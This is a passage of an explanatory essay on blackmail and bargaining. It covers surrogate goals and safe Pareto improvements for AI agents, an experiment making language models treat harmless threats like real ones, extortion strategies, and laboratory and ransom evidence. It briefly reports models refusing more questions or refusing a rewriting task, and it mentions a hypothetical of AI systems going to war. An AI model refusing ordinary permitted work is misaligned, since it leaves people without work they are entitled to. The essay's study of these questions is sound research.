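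Defendants who are offered plea bargains have an advantage over the mayors, because trials use up court time. A commenter estimates that if prosecutors stopped offering reasonable bargains, the number of trials would rise ten- or twentyfold, far more than the courts could handle. In the formula, *c* would rise with every refusal, so defendants wouldn't need to refuse almost unanimously to make the threats unprofitable. The same commenter recalls reading about an attempt to organise the defendants in one court district to refuse all bargains, but couldn't find out what happened and guesses that it failed. Each defendant can still get a shorter sentence by taking the bargain, however many others refuse.

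## Agreements that make failed threats less destructive

Refusing threats doesn't help a mayor whose boss threatens him anyway. If the boss then carries out the threat, both men end up worse off. Some researchers accept that some threats will fail and try to make those failures less destructive. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a conflict is played that leave no party worse off, however the original conflict would have gone.

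The best-known proposal is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the target really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's reading list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

### Threatening something harmless

In the mayor's case, the device would work like this:

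1. Before any threat arrives, the mayor hands all dealings with the boss to a representative, his chief of staff, and gives up the power to overrule her.
2. She comes to regard some harmless event as exactly as bad as the release of the secrets. The event might be the boss burning some of his own money, in an amount that costs him 1, the same as publishing.
3. The boss threatens to burn the money unless he gets his favour.
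4. The chief of staff responds as she would have responded to a threat to publish, and concedes just as often.
5. If she refuses, the boss burns his money. The secrets stay secret and the mayor loses nothing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that talks break down and the boss carries out his threat. Without the device, the mayor expects 0.9 × (-10) + 0.1 × (-100) = -19. With it, he expects 0.9 × (-10) + 0.1 × 0 = -9. The boss expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (-1) = 17.9 either way.

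The mayor still concedes 10 nine times in ten, and he would still be better off, with a payoff of 0, if nobody had found his secrets. The device removes the wasted harm but doesn't change the boss's leverage. The rules for ignoring threats are meant to change the division itself, so a boss who already has a file has less reason to resist this device than those rules.

| Chance of breakdown | Boss expects | Mayor expects without the device | Mayor expects with it |
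|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | -10 | -10 |
| 10% | 17.9 | -19 | -9 |
| 50% | 9.5 | -55 | -5 |

Breakdowns normally hurt the mayor, but the device makes him prefer them to giving in, because he would rather see a banknote burnt than grant a favour. He would therefore like his chief of staff to refuse every time. The boss knows this, so he needs to be sure that she really dreads the fire and that the mayor can't overrule her.

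### Improvements that need no forecast

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Their players delegate a game to representatives whose strategic skill they trust. By default, each player would tell his representative to play the game as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the players can do better by agreeing on different instructions, which may rule out some actions and tell the representatives to value outcomes differently than the players do.

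Many games have several reasonable solutions, and the players may not know which one their representatives will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play chicken or receive $5 each, which depends on how they would play chicken. Sometimes, though, the players can tell that one game would turn out better than another without knowing how either would turn out.

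To show this, we use an outcome correspondence, which matches each outcome of the original game with the outcome that the same representatives would reach in the new one. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if every possible outcome is matched with one that is at least as good for every player, and at least one is matched with an outcome that is strictly better for at least one player. The mayor's device meets this condition if the matching is as follows.

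| If the original game would have ended in | The new game ends in | Payoffs before (boss, mayor) | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | No threat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Threat and concession | Threat and concession | (20, -10) | (20, -10) |
| Threat refused, secrets released | Threat refused, money burnt | (-1, -100) | (-1, 0) |

Players can tell that this is an improvement without estimating the chance of a breakdown. The matching rests on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play. Second, as *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally, they reach matching outcomes in any two games that contain no such inferior actions and differ only in how they are labelled. Players can also chain matchings to compare two very different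 games through a series of small changes.

The mayor's case depends on the second assumption. The chief of staff's payoffs are 0, -10 and -100 in both games, so she should behave the same way in each. This is doubtful for people, since a ruined career stands out more, in Schelling's sense, than a small bonfire.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding safe Pareto improvements is closely tied to finding outcome correspondences. They also prove that, under specific assumptions about the representatives, the search is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. A person can search the mayor's game by hand, but agents with thousands of possible actions might miss improvements.

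### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who, unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's, assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. These probabilities may be mistaken, and each player chooses whatever looks best given them. Each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In this setting, a safe Pareto improvement is a way of rewriting the programs so that both players do at least as well as they would have with the original pair, whatever that pair was, and at least one player does better for some original pair.

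In one example, two AI assistants have to schedule a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each principal may be confident that the other's assistant will yield. If so, each submits a program that insists on its principal's favorite slot, and they never meet.

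The remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It keeps the player's original program as its default and checks whether the opponent's program can also renegotiate. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes an improvement, and they carry it out if both propose the same one. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. If the two assistants' defaults would clash because each insists on its favourite slot, the assistants can still meet in the third slot.

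When both players use such programs with the same list of improvements, the result is a safe Pareto improvement almost by construction. Showing that each player would choose such a program is harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that an opponent who doesn't end up renegotiating with a program treats it exactly as he would have treated its default. They also assume that a player who is otherwise indifferent prefers to renegotiate. Under these assumptions, each player always prefers some renegotiating program to his original one.

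Their main theorem is that, under similar assumptions, a player never loses by accepting improvements up to the point where each side gets the least it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game, this point is 1 each, the value of the third slot. They also prove that nothing better can be guaranteed in general.

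In the running example, the efficient outcomes range from 0 for both players, where nobody makes a threat, to 20 for the boss and -10 for the mayor, where the mayor always concedes. Each player's guaranteed minimum is what they would get by giving way completely, which is 0 for the boss and -10 for the mayor. In a collision, this guarantee leaves the mayor 90 better off and the boss 1 better off than they would be without it.

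This fallback and the surrogate goal affect each man's incentives differently. The next table again uses a 10% chance of breakdown. The last column shows how often the mayor can concede before threatening him becomes profitable, calculated with the earlier formula.

| What happens when talks fail | Payoffs then (boss, mayor) | Boss expects | Mayor expects | Mayor must concede less often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
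| The boss publishes | (-1, -100) | 17.9 | -19 | 4.8% |
| The boss burns money worth 1 to him | (-1, 0) | 17.9 | -9 | 4.8% |
| The boss burns money worth 0.5 to him | (-0.5, 0) | 17.95 | -9 | 2.4% |
| Both get the guaranteed minimum | (0, -10) | 18 | -10 | No safe rate |

With the guaranteed minimum, the mayor gains nothing by provoking a breakdown, since he would lose 10 either way. But the boss no longer loses anything when a threat fails, so the mayor can't deter him by refusing. With the surrogate goal, the boss still loses when a threat fails, so refusing can deter him, but the mayor has a reason to want threats to fail.

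The men may therefore disagree about which improvement to adopt, since the boss prefers the last row and the mayor prefers the second. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it can recreate the original standoff on a smaller scale. The theorem partly solves it, because it implies that each player should accept at least the minimum even before they agree on anything better.

### Why the boss would agree

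The mayor has reason to adopt a surrogate goal because it saves him 10. The boss has much less reason to switch threats. If burning money is exactly as bad for him as publishing, he gains nothing by switching, and he will keep threatening to publish if he has even a slight suspicion that the chief of staff is bluffing.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a way to compensate the blackmailer for this risk. The target can respond to a threat against its surrogate goal as it would to a threat against its real goals that costs more to carry out. If the chief of staff treats the burning of 0.5 like a publication that costs the boss 1, the boss expects 17.95 from the harmless threat instead of 17.9. This is still a weak incentive, because he does better by threatening to publish if there is more than about a 0.3% chance that she is pretending and will ignore the fire.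 Even if the harmless event cost him nothing, he could tolerate only about a 0.6% chance.

The boss has little incentive to accept the agreement because publishing does the boss little harm. The same one-sided leverage that makes the agreement so valuable to the target leaves the blackmailer with almost no losses to avoid.

The mayor can instead make real threats less rewarding. If his chief of staff concedes to threats of publication only 80% of the time, but still concedes to the harmless threat 90% of the time, the boss will prefer the harmless one unless the boss thinks the chance of a sham is above about 11%. The danger is that the boss ignores the arrangement, perhaps because he never understood it, in which case the mayor would expect -28 from a threat of publication instead of -19.

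A blackmailer may also refuse such an agreement in order to look dangerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises a 2026 post that lists signalling aggressiveness as one of three obstacles to agreement, along with the selection problem and the temptation to demand more.

### What each side must be able to check

An agent who expects failed threats to do little damage may bargain harder, as a driver with good insurance may take less care. If the mayor knows that a breakdown won't hurt him, he may pick a chief of staff who refuses half the time. The boss would then expect 9.5 instead of 17.9, so the agreement would have hurt him. The boss should take part only if he can check that the mayor's side is no firmer than it would have been without the agreement.

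DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other agent had stayed out of the arrangement. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other agent would stay out. An agent meets the first condition but not the second if it demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded 50% had it not expected the opponent to take part.

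The second condition matters to the mayor as well. If he chose a firm chief of staff because he was relying on the device, and a boss who has never heard of it threatens to publish, the mayor has an even chance of exposure and an expected payoff of -55. DiGiovanni says some researchers consider this condition important, though the precise argument for it is less clear.

Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is hard to verify even for someone who can read its code. Surrogate goals may make verification easier. If the mayor adopts the surrogate goal first and leaves every later decision to his chief of staff, she will set her policy while fearing the fire as much as publication, so she has no reason to be reckless. The boss would then only have to check what she cares about. The boss loses this assurance if the mayor decides how firm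 to be before appointing her. DiGiovanni lists as an open question whether surrogate goals avoid the need to verify hypothetical behaviour.

### How the device could bring more threats

A surrogate goal that leaves the boss's costs unchanged shouldn't make threats more profitable, but it might make him more comfortable with them. A boss who would hesitate to ruin a man, or would fear the police if he did, may feel much freer to burn his own money.

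The device can also let the blackmailer threaten again after a threat fails. Once the boss has published the secrets, he has nothing left to threaten with, but after a bonfire he still has his file. Suppose he makes one threat a year, with a 10% chance of breakdown each time, and stops if he ever publishes. Over 18 years the mayor would expect to lose about 161.5 without the device and 162 with it, and the gap keeps growing after that. The men can fix this by agreeing that the boss will destroy the file whenever a harmless threat fails, so that he has nothing left to threaten with, just as if he had published. The improvement was safe for a single encounter, but the payoffs for that encounter didn't include the file's future use.

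Another problem arises if the boss wants to make an example of the mayor, because a burnt banknote will frighten his other targets only if their representatives dread it too. He therefore has a reason to insist on real harm even when it costs him more.

### Is refusal better?

The guarantee compares the new arrangement only with the original one, a gap Oesterheld has pointed out in the case for surrogate goals. A mayor who could appoint a chief of staff who dreads bonfires could also appoint one who never gives in. If the boss foresees this and stays away, the mayor gets 0, which is better than -9.

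A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the LessWrong version of DiGiovanni's text, raises a similar objection. The commenter argues that smart agents will concede just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable, so they won't need special bargaining devices. The reply is that the blackmailer may already have committed himself, believing that the target would follow some other policy.

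The two approaches are compatible, and a mayor who always refuses may gain the most from combining them. He loses 100 whenever a committed boss threatens him with publication, but would lose nothing if the boss had committed to burning money instead. He can also easily treat both threats alike, since he ignores both. However, the boss has to choose the harmless threat before he learns that neither will work. If he already knew, he would do better to make no threat.

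### The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda

DiGiovanni's agenda, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, addresses the risk that powerful AI systems will make binding commitments to incompatible demands before they can check what the others have done. DiGiovanni favours safe Pareto improvements because agents can adopt them without agreeing on what is fair and, in the main examples, without changing what anyone demands. In one of these examples, "simulated conflict", two sides that would otherwise go to war accept the result of a simulated war.

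DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use such arrangements by default, but not with overwhelming probability. Developers, or the systems themselves, might rule them out by accident. As a precaution, for example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then could not adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no humans to ask.

The planned work has three parts:

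- Tests of whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or reason badly about them.
- Theory on when agents would individually choose to take part, along with a case for AI companies to keep the option open.
- Benchmarks and working methods for handing some of this research to AI assistants, which DiGiovanni has so far found mostly poor at it.

The theoretical part starts from known weaknesses in the 2024 theorem. The proof assumes that agents commit independently, though unpublished work suggests that its core argument holds without this assumption. An agent might also see everyone who uses such programs as easy to exploit, which would undermine the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. One of the paper's algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by pressing harder. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer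 conditional would fix this but has not yet confirmed this formally.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, report what they believe is the first experimental work in this area. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading the rumours. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threat is to do something nobody has any reason to mind.

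Some models tended never to give in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Before testing, Oesterheld and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the models' responses varied more and the models mostly ignored pointless threats.

They then compared four methods. The simplest is to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. The second is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired responses. The third uses three separate conversations. The model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. The fourth is the same as the third, except that a specially trained model does the rewriting.

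A model may be less likely to concede if it is told that a threat is harmless, much as the mayor is tempted to overrule his chief of staff. The three-step method addresses this by using separate conversations, so that the model making the decision is never told the threat was harmless.

The researchers measured success by sampling 20 responses per scenario and comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched these rates best, with the three-step method just behind and the simple prompt far worse. The ranking of the top two is somewhat uncertain because only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and in the three-step method that model refused to do the rewriting so often that it produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

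The methods differed more in their side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't go out of its way to save banknotes when there is no threat, so the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons. They estimate the change in the models' behaviour roughly as follows.

| Method | Change in behaviour where there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three separate steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
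| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

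The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also has no blackmailer, a limitation that testing newer models would not fix. The threats were fixed in advance and the models could only give in or refuse, so the results bear on whether a target can build a suitable representative, but not on whether anyone would choose to threaten its surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that real targets have more than two responses. A business facing a smear campaign can advertise in its own defence, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

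## Evidence from laboratory games and ransom cases

The language-model experiment had targets but no blackmailer. Experiments with people often have both, although the threats are small. A subject may lose a few euros or sit out ten rounds, but the experiments don't expose anyone's secrets. In ransom cases the stakes are real, but no experimenter decides who receives a threat or who pays.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

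In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments had suggested that kind and fair strategies did best. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a family of strategies that are neither kind nor fair.

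These strategies let a player hold her surplus at a fixed multiple of her opponent's without the opponent's consent, and she only has to remember the previous round. Each player's surplus is their average payoff minus the payoff of 1 that each gets when both always defect. For example, the following strategy sets the multiple at 3.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that she cooperates now |
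|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only her opponent cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

If her opponent always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. She earns 3 in each of those 7 rounds and 5 in each of the other 4, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. He earns 3 in each of the same 7 rounds and nothing in the other 4, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. Her surplus is 2.73 and his is 0.91, so the multiple is 3.

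He does best by never defecting, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) also notes. To keep the multiple at 3, she has to balance each round of mutual cooperation with 4/7 of a round in which she exploits him, which gives him an average surplus of 10/11 per round. Each round in which he exploits her requires 13/7 rounds in which she exploits him, and his average surplus is then only 3/4 per round. Mutual defection gives him no surplus.

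Press and Dyson's formulas give the following averages for other multiples.

| Multiple | Extortioner earns | Opponent earns by always cooperating | What he would lose by always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |

The extortioner can get at most 13/3, or about 4.33, from an opponent who always cooperates. As she approaches that limit, his surplus shrinks to zero and he has no reason to keep cooperating.

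The extortioner's opponent is in a much better position than the mayor. If the multiple is 3 and he defects for good, he gives up 0.91 a round and she gives up 2.73. He also ends up no worse off than if neither of them had ever cooperated, whereas a mayor who refuses ends up 100 below where he started. The extortioner's threat is different too, because defecting always gives her a higher payoff in the current round, and she would defect every time if her opponent couldn't respond. She gives him too little in return for his cooperation, and her strategy doesn't require her to carry out a threat at a loss. The result is therefore not evidence about whether a blackmailer would do so.

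Press and Dyson's simulations bear on the earlier argument that a fixed policy beats an opponent who adapts to it. In them, an extortioner with a fixed strategy played an opponent who made small changes to his own whenever they raised his payoff. The opponent always ended up cooperating fully, though Press and Dyson haven't proved that this must happen. They remark that the extortioner can set her strategy and then leave it alone. A longer memory than hers doesn't help her opponent, since for any strategy that uses it, some strategy with a shorter memory gives the same results.

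An opponent who realises that she can change her strategy may defect for a while, reducing both their payoffs, in the hope that she will lower the multiple. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. If she has stopped watching and left her strategy fixed, he reduces his own payoff for no gain, so he has to judge whether she is still watching.

The outcome is friendlier if both players know about these strategies. Each player can also set the other's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. They could therefore agree to give each other 3, and neither would then gain by defecting. This is one of the few results in which equal power over each other leads directly to a fair outcome, though the players still have to agree to it.

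Extortioners also do badly against one another. If each holds her surplus at three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so both players earn 1. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that in evolving populations, selection replaces extortioners with generous players, who then resist replacement by extortioners. When a generous player meets an opponent, either both earn the mutual-cooperation payoff or the generous player earns less. This supports the earlier point that bullying works only against those who give in. It is weak evidence about the boss and the mayor, who don't swap roles or copy whichever strategy is doing well.

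People resist extortion more than the simulated opponent did. In an earlier experiment by Hilbe and others, subjects cooperated with extortionate strategies only half as often as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that the earlier subjects may have had too little opportunity to learn. Subjects' beliefs about their opponent may also explain the difference. In a later paper, Hilbe and two colleagues write that extortion works well when people are told they face an anonymous institution whose strategy is fixed in advance. Press and Dyson's argument would predict this, because people cannot change such an institution's strategy by resisting.

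### Players who can replace their partners

*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) gives one player a power that the others lack. The participants were 167 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. The students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 rounds, without knowing when it would end. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents, and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 cents and the other player got nothing.

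Each group had one "double player", who played separate games against two "single players". In 17 groups, these three players stayed together throughout. Another 29 groups had a third single player, who began on the bench and earned nothing there. Every ten rounds, the double player could replace one of the active single players with the one on the bench, but the single players could not replace anybody.

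Hilbe and colleagues called a double player an extortioner if his cooperation rate was at least 10% below that of his single players and the most cooperative single player earned more than the least cooperative one. The second condition excludes people who defected without giving their partners a reason to cooperate. One of the 17 double players without the power to replace met both conditions, compared with 13 of the 29 (45%) who had it.

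| Average earnings per interaction, in cents | Double player | Single players |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 20.7 | 18.8 |
| Replacement possible, all groups | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| Replacement possible, extortioner | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Replacement possible, no extortioner | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The extortioners earned 5 cents more per interaction than the other double players with the same power, and their partners earned 6 cents less. Extortioners cooperated in 37% of rounds and their partners in 59%. The extortioners earned more than half of their money in rounds where they defected against a cooperating partner.

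A single player who cooperated half the time or less had a 51% chance of being replaced at the next opportunity, compared with 17% for one who cooperated more often. The few who tried to resist an extortioner were soon replaced. By the end, many replaced players seem to have regretted their early choices. In groups with an extortioner, the least cooperative single player earned €4.59 on average, compared with €7.53 in the other groups.

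The power to replace did not lower the average earnings of active single players, who made 19.4 cents per interaction with it and 18.8 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. It made people more cooperative, which offset what the extortioners took. But these figures exclude the time that somebody in each group spent sitting out and earning nothing.

The experiment supports the claim that one-sided power changes how people divide the gains from cooperation, but it is less clear which bargaining rule they followed. A benched player gets nothing, so a single player's disagreement payoff is 0. If the double player expects the replacement to defect, his own disagreement payoff is 10, and Nash's solution is still 30 cents each. If he can count on the replacement to cooperate fully, his disagreement payoff is 30, and Nash's solution gives him 40 and the single player 15. On this calculation,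 the double player's advantage comes from having someone waiting on the bench, just as the official's comes from having ten applicants for one license.

The boss has no second mayor to replace the first. Replacing a player also costs the double player nothing directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether people make or carry out threats at their own expense. A slight majority of the players with this power did not use it to take advantage of their partners.

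### One person with the power to punish

Hoeft and Mill made the threat more direct in *Abuse of power* (2024). They put 384 participants in Bonn into groups of four for 30 rounds. Each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid half a token to each of the four members, so contributing a token cost the giver half a token but helped the group as a whole. Each member earned 40 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed anything.

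Only one randomly chosen member of each group could punish others by deducting tokens from their earnings, and that member kept the role throughout. Punishing cost nothing, and the punisher did not keep the deducted tokens. Hoeft and Mill counted punishment as abuse when the punisher had contributed less than the person punished.

Of the 96 punishers, 83.3% did this at least once. Punishers contributed an average of 9.38 tokens a round, and the others contributed 16.19. Before any deductions, these averages imply that a punisher earned about 39.6 tokens a round and each of the others about 32.8. The punisher earned almost as much as under full cooperation, while the others earned noticeably less, though still more than if nobody had contributed. The power to punish probably helped to sustain the common pot as well as giving the punisher a larger share of the earnings, but the experiment had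 no group without a punisher for comparison.

Half of the punishers could deduct up to 30 tokens a round, just enough to cancel what all three other players would gain by contributing nothing instead of everything. The rest could deduct up to 120, enough to wipe out the other players' earnings. Comparing the two groups comes close to testing whether a boss gains by finding a more damaging secret. The average contributions of the people under threat were as follows.

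| | Punisher has 30 tokens | Punisher has 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Members see only the group's total contribution | 15.27 | 16.02 |
| Members see each person's contribution | 16.62 | 16.87 |

Making the threat four times as large hardly changed what the others contributed. Nobody could contribute more than 20 tokens, and the smaller threat was already enough to make contributing worthwhile. The running game has a similar limit under Nash's solution, where a worse secret stops helping the boss once the mayor concedes every time. The CoCo value gives a larger threat a larger reward when the threatener can demand unlimited cash, but the experiment can't test that case.

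When members saw only the total, the gap between what punishers demanded and what they gave grew faster over time among punishers with the larger threat of 120 tokens than among those with 30. Showing everyone's contributions cut the average gap among punishers with 120 tokens from 8.54 tokens to 4.03. It didn't significantly change the average gap among those with 30, and if anything their abuse grew slightly faster. The observers had no way to hold anyone to account, so shame or a sense of responsibility may explain the difference, but the experiment wasn't designed to identify the motive.

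Punishers were also fairly predictable. Someone who repeated a contribution that had drawn a penalty had a 90% chance of another penalty. Targets could therefore learn the policy and adapt to it, much as they would to a visible commitment. But a punisher who loses nothing by punishing doesn't need to commit. If the loss from carrying out a threat is zero in the earlier formula for how often a target can safely give in, the target has no safe rate.

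Some of this behaviour may not be extortion. Hoeft and Mill consider whether punishers felt entitled to contribute less because they did the work of monitoring the group. In a separate study, however, people playing or judging the same game thought it inappropriate for a punisher to contribute less than the others. Most punishers contributed either everything or nothing.

### Does it help to have a threat of one's own?

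In 1960, Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss reported an experiment in which some of the weaker players, unlike those described so far, could do much harm in return. Two players ran trucking companies called Acme and Bolt, and each had to move a truck to its destination as quickly as possible, since time cost money. The short route had a one-lane stretch that the trucks had to cross in opposite directions. If they met there, one had to back up. Each player could also take a long, winding road, but would lose at least 10 cents a trip by doing so.

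The players could do well by taking turns on the short road. In one condition, they could only get in each other's way. In another, Acme controlled a gate that could block Bolt's truck on the short road. In the last, each company had a gate. Deutsch and Krauss reported these average earnings over 20 trips, in cents of imaginary money:

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
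| Neither | 122 | 81 | 203 |
| Acme only | -119 | -287 | -406 |
| Both | -407 | -469 | -875 |

When only Acme had a gate, Acme earned 241 cents less than when neither player had one, and Bolt earned 368 cents less. Giving Bolt a gate as well cost Bolt another 182 cents and Acme another 288. *The Face of Bargaining* gives the same ordering, with agreement hardest when both players could threaten and payoffs highest when neither could. *Negotiation In Psychology*, a popular account of the game, also notes that the player without a gate did better when only the other player had one than when both did.

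The second gate reduced Acme's lead from 168 cents to 62, which made it worth having if Bolt cared only about finishing close to Acme, but it left Bolt with less money.

Deutsch and Krauss's experiment is a problem for the idea that equal threats cancel. In the money version, an equal file on the boss saves the mayor $49.50 because both men foresee the harm and agree not to cause it. Deutsch and Krauss's players could also threaten each other, but they often failed to agree. This suggests that a weaker party should not acquire a weapon on the assumption that neither side will use it. The experiment doesn't refute the CoCo value as a guide for an arbitrator, because that value describes what the players could divide if they settled.

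The trucking game is also a poor model of a boss with a file for other reasons. Closing a gate delays the other truck but destroys nothing permanently, and the player can use the gate again on the next trip. A player may also close it to get through first, without trying to extract a promise. Because the money was imaginary, pride and amusement probably mattered more than they would have with a month's wages at stake. The mayor's file on the boss might deter better than a gate because the loss would be real and permanent, but the game can't show that it would.

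### Unequal power can also prevent agreement

Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found more conflict between unequal bargainers than between equal ones. In Jena, 244 men took turns proposing how to divide a sum that started at €16. Whenever a player rejected an offer, the amount available to each player shrank. Players had more power if their amount shrank more slowly, because they lost less by waiting, or if they made the first offer.

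In the equal version, the first mover lost 40% of his amount after each rejection and the other player lost 30%. Moving first roughly made up for the faster loss, so standard theory predicts a split of 52 to 48. In the unequal version, the first mover lost only 5% each time, so the predicted split is 90 to 10. Theory also predicts that the second player will accept the first offer in both versions, since both players know everything that matters and delay only wastes money.

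| | Equal power | Unequal power |
|---|---|---|
| First mover's predicted share | 52% | 90% |
| First mover's average opening demand | 53% | 58% |
| Agreements in the first round | About 85% | About 73% |
| Average number of rounds | 1.42 | 2.43 |

The powerful players asked for far less than they could have in theory. Even so, their opponents rejected the first offer more often than players in equal negotiations did, and talks took a round longer on average. The experimenter had to stop 2.6% of the unequal negotiations and none of the equal ones.

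Vollstädt suggests that unequal players disagree about what counts as an equal split. After one rejection in the unequal version, the stronger player had €15.20 to draw on and the weaker had €11.20. After four, by the same rule, they had about €13.00 and €3.80. "Half each" could then mean half of each player's own amount, which gives the stronger player €6.50 and the weaker €1.90, or it could mean the same number of euros for both. In one long negotiation, each man kept proposing the meaning that favoured himself. Kokotajlo's two AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale, and go to war because they use different rules for a fair split.

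Some of the unequal bargainers also had to imagine themselves in the other's place before every decision. This didn't help, and they took 2.46 rounds on average. Of 33 first movers who entered an opening demand above half and then said they would reject it in the other man's position, only 15 lowered it, and five raised it.

Deutsch and Krauss's finding that equality was harmful doesn't contradict Vollstädt's finding that it was helpful, because they made their players equal in different ways. Bolt became Acme's equal by gaining a gate, which added a way to do damage. In the equal version of Vollstädt's game, the first mover was less able to wait, and neither player gained a new way to do damage. Applied to the mayor, the two results favour shrinking the boss's file over compiling a second one. This is only an analogy, because Vollstädt's players could delay an agreement but not threaten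 anything else, so her results don't show how people respond to blackmail.

### Ransoms for hostages

Most families of kidnap victims have no way to threaten the kidnappers. Governments can pursue the kidnappers, but usually not quickly enough to free a particular hostage. Kidnapping is therefore closer to one-sided leverage than the laboratory games are, and ransom cases can show whether concessions attract further threats.

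In a 2016 article in the *European Journal of Political Economy*, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler studied kidnappings by terrorists. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnapping. For 2001 to 2013, they estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%. The deaths of terrorists generally did not reduce kidnapping.

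These estimates support the claim that giving in invites more threats, but they don't show that refusing is best for the target, because that also depends on how much the target loses when it refuses. Suppose we treat the highest estimate as the effect of switching from always refusing to always conceding, so that a government would face 100 kidnappings if it always refused and 187 if it always conceded. With the mayor's payoffs, it would lose 10,000 by always refusing and 1,870 by always conceding. We found earlier that the mayor should refuse only if refusers receive less than a tenth as many threats as payers, and in this example they receive more than half as many.

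A refused kidnapping may not be ten times as bad as a conceded one, because ransoms can pay for weapons and future kidnappings, whose victims may come from other countries. Once a government counts these harms, a conceded kidnapping may be nearly as bad as a refused one, or worse, though the victim's family will reasonably see it differently.

Any such estimate is hard to interpret because governments do not concede at random. A government may be more willing to pay where many of its citizens are at risk, and kidnappers would take more of them there even if it never paid. Kidnappers who happen to take a rich hostage may also continue because they expect to find others, not because anyone's policy has changed. If a government that claims to refuse sometimes pays secretly through a company or another state, researchers will wrongly count it among those that refuse and probably underestimate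 the difference between paying and refusing.

If kidnappers avoid Americans and take more Italians instead, refusing to pay ransoms has helped Americans without reducing kidnapping overall. But kidnappers often take whoever is available and learn the hostage's nationality afterwards. A country's reputation for refusing can't then protect its citizens from being captured.

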